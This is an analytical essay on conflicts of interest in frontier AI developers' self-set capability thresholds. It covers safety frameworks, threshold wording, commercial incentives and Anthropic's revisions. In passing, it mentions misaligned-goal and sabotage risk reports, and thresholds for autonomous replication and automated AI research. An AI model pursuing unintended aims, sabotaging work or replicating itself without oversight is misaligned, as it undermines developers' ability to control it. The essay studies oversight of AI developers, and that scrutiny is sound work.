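# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI developers set their own capability thresholds

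## How AI developers came to set their own danger thresholds

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published rules for themselves about when a model becomes too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing, without extra protection. Each company has its own name for these rules, but they are generally called safety frameworks. They cover thresholds, tests, safeguards and who makes the decisions.

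Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a typical one. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. The threshold includes no number and does not define how much help is significant. Someone therefore has to judge whether a particular model fits the description, and at present that person usually works for the company that built the model and hopes to sell it.

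*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. Developers use a proxy because nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to an attack. They can at least test whether a model can troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure, and presume that beyond a certain level of skill the risk is unacceptable unless protections improve.

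### From a proposal to an industry practice

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out a policy in which a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted five things in such a policy:

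- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on
- the protections needed to contain the risk
- evaluation procedures that catch warning signs early
- a planned response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check compliance and the rules do not change in a rush or out of sight

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer this as a permanent way to govern the industry. A month after posting the proposal, it reworded a paragraph because readers feared it would be read as an argument against regulation. METR wanted to start with companies because they could write, try out and revise such policies quickly, and regulators could later draw on tested procedures and people who had run them. It also acknowledged that outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves.

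Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, which followed consultations with several parties. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described a set of protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting". It highlighted a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind its models, which Anthropic abandoned in a 2026 rewrite. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The framework created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind published its first framework in 2024.

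Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to Pistillo's summary, the signatories promised to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without mitigation, and identify and apply the mitigations. Each company could define its own thresholds, and had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish how it would meet the commitments.

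By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also count at least twelve frameworks in *International AI Safety Report* and note that the number more than doubled within the year. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

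### From threat model to release

Between a finished model and its release lie several judgements, and an error in an early one carries through to all the later ones.

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm, including who would misuse it, what stops them today, and what the system would change. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the developers' industry body, describes companies building these accounts in consultation with outside specialists. The company makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders, reviews and approves the threat models. Anthropic chooses its own and explains its criteria in its Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk from all its models. The companies' choices differ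 a good deal. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A company is unlikely to test for a danger that its threat models leave out.

Developers next decide where to set each capability threshold and how to word it. OpenAI sets its lower threshold for biological weapons, called High, at "meaningful" help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that only matches what other tools already offer could stay below Meta's threshold and still cross OpenAI's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves them after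 consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Developers have little method to guide these decisions. The Frontier Model Forum explains in detail how to run tests but acknowledges that it offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need safeguards. It leaves that to future work, which would have to weigh evidence together with views about how much risk is acceptable.

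Testing is the best developed part of the chain. The Forum describes three common approaches. The cheapest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe, which takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes one specific obstacle, such as novices' lack of laboratory skill. This can take a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous sequence of steps, and testers compare the success rates of those who use the model with those who don't. Simulations give the most direct evidence, but they cost so much that developers may not be able to run one for every model.

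The developer chooses the assessment method, and its own staff carry out most of the assessment. At most frontier developers, the assessment team is separate from the team building the model. Accounts conflicted in August 2026 over who does this work at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

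Someone must then judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Test scores alone rarely settle this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reported that after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. In cybersecurity it means, roughly, that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capability level and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, staff draft the Risk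 Report, which includes an assessment of whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether that assessment is adequate.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, someone must judge whether its safeguards are adequate for people to use it or for the company to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a model that reaches High can be deployed, and it applies the same test during development to a model that reaches Critical. The company decides what is sufficient, again with the Safety Advisory Group making a recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks and found that none had a measurable standard for safeguards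 against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.

The last step is the release decision. At Anthropic, the same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make it and then inform the board and the Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision only when marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead, meaning the company argues that its model adds little to the risk from other available models. At OpenAI, leadership decides and may do so without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse the decision. At Amazon, a result above the threshold goes to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president responsible for the team that developed the model. Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies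 at least half marks for their go/no-go procedures, but found it unclear in most cases who has the final say or a veto. They graded documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

### What makes this a conflict of interest

Nearly everyone in that chain works for the company whose product is being judged, a position that professional ethics calls a conflict of interest. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the usual definition in a 1993 article on doctors' finances in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. On that definition, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest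 is the patient's health, and income is a secondary interest. For a frontier developer judging its own model, the primary interest is public safety, and the secondary interests include revenue, investors' expectations and the company's position against its rivals.

Under this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has one even if every operation she recommends is the right one. Thompson defined it this way because outsiders usually cannot see a person's motives, so it makes more sense to regulate the circumstances than to wait for proof of corruption. The secondary interest is not shameful in itself, since doctors have to earn a living and AI companies have to pay for computers. It becomes a problem when it weighs more than it should in a decision that affects someone else.

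Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The Institute of Medicine's report considers how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The seriousness depends partly on how many people the harm would reach and whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. Frontier developers do badly on most of these factors. A word like "significantly" in a threshold leaves them wide discretion, and a biological weapon could harm millions of people who never dealt with the company.

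Developers do sometimes decide against their short-term commercial interest. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's designation of Astra looks like another case. These decisions are evidence of how the companies have behaved so far, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. Critics sometimes forget that the conflict does not show that any particular determination was wrong.

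### Author, examiner and judge

Critics often say that developers are "grading their own homework", which somewhat understates the conflict of interest, because a pupil who marks her own homework still answers questions set by a teacher. A frontier developer is the party under examination and also holds three other roles. It writes the standard, which means choosing the threat models, setting the thresholds and deciding what safeguards each threshold requires. It acts as examiner by choosing and running the tests. It also acts as judge, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to approve the release.

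At Anthropic, the same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the policy and rule on the assessments made under it. The board must approve the changes, but the company can rewrite the policy on its own. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company has always been able to revise the policy, even if many readers saw the early versions as a way for the company to bind itself.

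Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026, OpenAI was simultaneously testing Astra, deciding whether the model had reached Critical, and rewriting the framework that defines Critical. OpenAI eventually declared that Astra had reached Critical. There is no sign that it changed the threshold to suit the model, although it had the power to do so.

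Writing a threshold, testing a model against it and judging the result are separate roles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. American carmakers test their own cars and make the initial judgment by certifying that they comply, but a federal agency writes the safety standards and can run its own tests and order a recall. If an outside laboratory took over all the testing of AI models, the developer would still decide what the results meant and could still reword the threshold. If a legislature wrote the threshold instead, the developer would still announce whether its model had reached it.

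In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and which of those cases are adequate. Under the same policy, however, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make those decisions about the company's own models.

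## How commercial incentives distort a threshold decision

The executives who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold usually have to do so before they are sure. If they declare a crossing, the company immediately faces a delayed release, extra safeguards or lost customers. If they wrongly decide that the model hasn't crossed, the harm comes later and falls mostly on people outside the company. This can push the company's interest far from the public's.

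### The arithmetic of declaring

Let p be the probability, given the available evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the cost of declaring a crossing, and H the harm that follows if the model has crossed and nobody acts. The company bears only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, lost business and the like. Assume for now that a declaration prevents the harm completely.

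A declaration costs the company C whether or not the model has really crossed. Silence costs it nothing if the model is below the threshold and sH if the model is above it, which averages out at p × s × H. So the company gains from declaring only when

p > C / (sH)

Society bears all of the harm, so its trigger is lower:

p > C / H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a declaration costs the company $1 billion, a missed crossing would do $100 billion of damage, and the company would bear 5% of that damage. Declaring benefits society once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1%, but it benefits the company only above 20%. Between those probabilities, the company does better by not declaring. At 10%, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's share is only $500 million, half the cost of a declaration.

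If the cost of declaring rises to $10 billion and nothing else changes, the company's trigger is 200% and society's is 10%. No probability can reach 200%, so the company never gains from declaring. Even if its executives were certain of a crossing, the company would lose $10 billion by declaring and $5 billion by not declaring.

The developer partly controls C through its safety framework. C is much larger if the framework requires a long pause after a crossing than if it requires a better filter on the model's outputs. Harsher requirements are not necessarily safer, because they take effect only when someone at the company declares a crossing, and they increase the pressure not to declare one. The best counterargument is that a developer who expects a harsh consequence will build the safeguards early, so that C is small by the time the test results come in, but this works only if the developer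 can build them in time.

The calculation leaves out several things. A declaration rarely prevents all of the harm, because safeguards fail and rivals may release something similar. If it prevented only half, both triggers in the first example would double, to 40% and 2%. C also differs somewhat between the company and society. Some of the company's lost sales go to a competitor, which is no loss to society, while the company's accounts omit the benefits people would have gotten from the model. Executives also have options besides declaring or not declaring, such as testing for another month or adding safeguards as a precaution without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

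The calculation also assumes that the company cares only about its own losses. If its executives instead count a dollar of harm to strangers as ten cents of their own, their effective share of the harm rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the trigger in the first example falls from 20% to about 7%. Even slight concern for others therefore lowers the trigger substantially when C is small, but in the $10 billion example it lowers the trigger only to 69%.

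Finally, the calculation takes p as given. In practice the company's own staff estimate p, so a stake in the answer can distort the estimate itself.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described this in February 2026. Under the old policy, he said, people generally understood the next thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research to require security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it enough to have a similar effect.

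Karnofsky thought that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have severely damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public, while rivals carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

C was huge at those thresholds, but much smaller in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So Anthropic acted on uncertain evidence when C was smaller, whereas an insider felt strong pressure against doing so when C was huge. These two episodes fit the calculation, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

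Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because he was arguing for a rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, citing the pressure as one reason, and he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Still, his admission of pressure is more believable because it does not make the company look good. His assurance that the pressure changed nothing is weaker evidence, because people under pressure cannot easily judge how well they resisted it.

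Anthropic responded by reducing what it loses when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, without automatically triggering a pause, and Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. GovAI found the new reports valuable but worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. Both can be right. Anthropic did later declare a crossing under the new policy, but a declaration with few consequences for the company may also do little to protect the public.

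### The money at stake

The hypothetical costs of $1 billion and $10 billion are plausible for a company of Anthropic's size. Its finances became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, about fourteen times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, or roughly $180 million a day. At that rate, if a declaration cost Anthropic a quarter of its sales for three weeks, it would lose close to $1 billion in revenue.

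Anthropic has less room than most companies to cut spending when sales fall, because it has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, by Tully's count, and cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. During a long pause, Anthropic would have to keep paying for data centres while losing some of its revenue to other companies.

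The share offering in November also exposed Anthropic's threshold decisions to the stock market's reaction. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). At that valuation, a fall of two-thirds of one percent in the share price erases $10 billion in market value. Shareholders would lose far more if one of the company's models contributed to a catastrophe, so executives protecting the share price have reason both to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold and to avoid missing a real crossing. But the market would react to a declaration the same day, whereas a missed crossing might do no visible harm for years, or ever.

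Anthropic's employees have a personal stake in the company's commercial success. At the offer price, their combined equity was worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 people (Fore 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). By the end of the first day's trading, the total had passed $270 billion (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Holdings differ widely between early and recent hires, but a 1% fall in the share price costs an employee with the average $44 million holding $440,000. The people who test a developer's models for dangerous capabilities also own some of its stock, unless the developer pays them differently from everyone else.

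Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, Fore reports, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Anyone planning to sell then has a reason to prefer that bad news come later. Once they have sold, they bear less of any later loss, so their s falls. The seven founders, whose stakes are worth about $19.9 billion each at the offer price, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That weakens their motive to enrich themselves, although a founder who wants to fund charities still has a reason to want the stock to do well.

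Competition makes delaying a release more expensive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz partly blames on users' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A developer can apparently lose ground within a single quarter when a rival has the better model. But OpenAI had declared Astra Critical, so a declaration does not necessarily drive customers away. Its commercial effect depends largely on whether the developer can still sell the model afterwards.

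Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI development, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds covers nearly the same ability, that of a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Reaching that threshold would be a sign of danger but also a commercial triumph, so the company would have strong reasons to want the capability and much less reason to want the restrictions that might come with it.

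### How a stake distorts honest judgement

Commercial incentives can distort a threshold decision without anyone lying. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most biased audits come from honest people who interpret ambiguous evidence in their client's favour without noticing. In one of their experiments, students received identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The researchers then asked everyone to estimate the company's true value privately and paid them for accuracy, so participants had no reason to skew their answers. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors.

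Professional auditors were biased too, despite their experience. The same researchers gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases and asked whether the accounting met the accepted standards. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors in the first group were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts, even though nobody's income depended on the answer.

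*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared participants' public statements with their private judgements and found the two similarly biased, which suggests that participants believed what they said. If that holds at AI companies, telling staff to be honest will not help much. A threshold that depends on whether a model can "significantly help" a novice gives staff at least as much room for interpretation as an accounting rule gives an auditor.

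In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest can worsen the bias it is meant to remedy. They asked participants to guess the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jar closely. When both sides earned more for accurate guesses, the advisers suggested about $16.50 on average. When advisers earned more for high guesses, the average suggestion rose to about $20 if the guessers did not know about the incentive and to $24 if they did.

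Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than when the conflict was hidden. Cain and his colleagues suggested that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning and expected guessers to discount their figures.

Later results are mixed. The same three researchers again found harmful effects of disclosure in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, found no harmful effects in a different advice game. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose to avoid a conflict, having to disclose it led more of them to do so. A developer could apply that finding by paying its assessors in cash instead of shares.

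Auditors' bias may also depend on the setting. Ronald King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002) found that participants playing auditors trusted managers too readily when they worked alone, but not when they belonged to a group with strong norms. Neither King's study nor Ismayilov and Potters's exactly repeated the experiments it challenged, so neither is strictly a failed replication.

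In 2012, Bazerman and several co-authors reported a related finding, that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. The same team could not reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. The auditor and coin-jar studies do not rely on those data, but the episode is a reason to distrust simple psychological fixes for dishonesty.

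Applying these findings to AI companies takes some guesswork. Auditors usually have no strong views about a client's product, whereas many people who test models for dangerous capabilities took the job because they fear a catastrophe, which could bias them towards seeing danger in unclear results. The experiments support the fairly modest conclusion that sincerity and expertise are weak protection against bias when the evidence is ambiguous and the employer prefers one answer.

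### Incentives towards caution

Anything that makes the company bear more of the harm raises s and lowers its trigger. At s = 50%, the company in the first example would gain from declaring once the probability reached 2%, close to society's trigger of 1%. Liability is the most direct way to raise s that far. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share offering, according to Tully, so it could have paid for all $100 billion of harm in the example. But its share of the harm would stay low because it is hard to prove in court that a particular model made an attack possible when the attacker also used textbooks, laboratory equipment and perhaps other models.

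For larger disasters, a company's assets limit how much of the damage it can pay for. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.5 trillion could cover at most 15% of it, even if the courts took everything. Insurance normally helps, because insurers can charge careless clients more. But Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

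Reputational damage takes effect faster than a lawsuit. Tully reports that 11,900 business customers each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Because they can leave at any time, a visible safety failure could cost the company substantial revenue within weeks. But these customers' concerns overlap only partly with the risks the thresholds cover. A bank, for example, wants a model that keeps its data private and does what its staff ask, but it has no special reason to check whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

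Caution can damage a company's reputation too. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by directing federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic now warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, and of customers delaying or abandoning purchases. The case concerned limits on use, not a capability threshold, but it shows a developer so far keeping a restriction despite the commercial harm.

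As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of this duty. The duty makes it easier for directors to accept a large C without breaching their obligations to shareholders, but it does not force them to. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue if the directors balance these interests badly.

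Staff may be the strongest check on commercial pressure, because their departures can hurt a company before any disaster happens. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom will leave over safety. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. Equity can weaken this threat, because employees still waiting for most of their stock have a great deal to lose by resigning over a bad decision. Those who have already sold millions of dollars in shares can easily afford to leave.

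## Drawing and redrawing the line

Commercial pressure can bias a company's estimate of the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The company can also lower that probability by rewording the threshold so that the same model, with the same test results, falls short. It can do this without making a false statement, because it is changing the definition of a crossing.

### What a company chooses when it writes a threshold

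A company first chooses which dangers get a threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a potentially serious risk but set no threshold for them, because the right one was "not clear at present". The policy's rewrite that month dropped the category without settling what the threshold should be, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy required nothing in response to the stronger result. Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from general release, but it could truthfully have reported that the model crossed no cyber threshold.

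Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's October 2024 threshold, which the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI now lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its "research categories", for which it is still working out threat models. There may be good reasons for these changes, since a nuclear weapon requires material that a chatbot can't supply.

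The company also decides how much harm counts as severe. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI sets the level for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would count as severe at xAI but not at OpenAI.

A threshold also specifies how much a model must help. A more demanding phrase than "significantly help" leaves staff less to interpret but can favour the company more. If a model must "fully substitute" for a company's researchers, one that does 95% of their work has not crossed the threshold.

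The help a model gives also has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's October 2024 threshold used the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2% chance of making a weapon with 2021 tools, 6% with last year's models and 8% with the new one. The new model quadruples the novice's chances compared with 2021, but raises them by only a third compared with last year's models. A company that chooses the later baseline, and updates it each year, can keep reporting small increases while the novice's overall chance of success keeps growing.

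Finally, a company can choose whether to state how much risk it will tolerate. A full statement would give both a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Stelling and colleagues found no company that gives a full statement. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the scoring and two others checked it. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Overall, Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 54%.

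These scores need careful interpretation because the criteria are deliberately ambitious, Anthropic's score is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study also checks only whether a framework contains a threshold, so a company could score well with one that is far too high. But the missing tolerances are a serious gap, because outsiders have nothing to compare a company's thresholds with if it promises only to keep risk "acceptable".

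### Putting thresholds on one scale

Differences in wording make the three leading developers' thresholds hard to compare. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's describes the consequences, as "additional expected harm at severe scale". In biology, Anterola and colleagues found that the three companies' lower thresholds mean roughly the same thing. The upper thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are much harder to compare, and Google DeepMind has no upper threshold for biology.

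Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, which any of them could exceed. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they would base it on expected harm:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempted attacks, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from a successful attack. The model's contribution is the total with the model minus the total without it, adjusted for how freely the company releases the model.

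By the researchers' figures, a leading model open to the public would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion worldwide. They compare this with a $1 billion limit taken from the definition of catastrophe in California's and New York's AI laws, but the comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the calculation ignores AI's help to defenders. Still, if defenders stopped all the extra phishing and other everyday crime, $18 billion would remain. That remainder scales with the worldwide total, so it would still be nearly $4 billion if the total were $100 billion, the low end of the estimate.

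Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold for biological weapons. This counts somewhat in the companies' favour because, although a vague threshold is convenient for a developer, nobody else can currently defend a precise one either.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to obtain resources and run copies of itself without human help. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recalls that a model qualified by succeeding at 50% of a set of test tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would trigger more testing but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work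 of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up progress.

Anthropic (2026) said in the policy's change log that the policy's first year had shown a need for more flexibility. It also disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but they make it hard to know how close its models had come to the old threshold. It released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after the policy change.

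Some revisions added thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its research threshold in two, with one level for models that could automate entry-level work and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

The entry-level threshold lasted less than a year after that. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic published its rewritten policy, which had no entry-level threshold. The timing looks bad, although the change saved Anthropic little work. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain how it was handling the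 risk of models with misaligned goals, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same material.

The rewrite kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it described as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of improvement in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. This condition is harder to meet, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The new wording also measures acceleration against the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which outsiders can't look up as they could the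 pace of 2018–2024.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In the April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that, at face value, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. It called this "a very literal reading" that missed the risks the policy was meant to address. It did not treat the threshold as crossed, and expected to revise the wording.

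Under the current wording, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such weapons. It would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to take an agent from design to release, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat of concern more closely. The new threshold requires a much more capable model but covers less severe disasters, since damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. It is also far more precise, and Anthropic disclosed the problem before fixing it. Even so, Anthropic rewrote its own threshold in response to its models meeting the earlier wording.

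In July Anthropic returned to the research threshold and added a second condition. Progress must still be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, but it must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic illustrates progress with growth in effective computing power, which compounds, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly multiple. If Anthropic expected ninefold yearly growth but had once sustained twelvefold, the April wording would put the threshold at 81-fold growth and the July wording at 144-fold.

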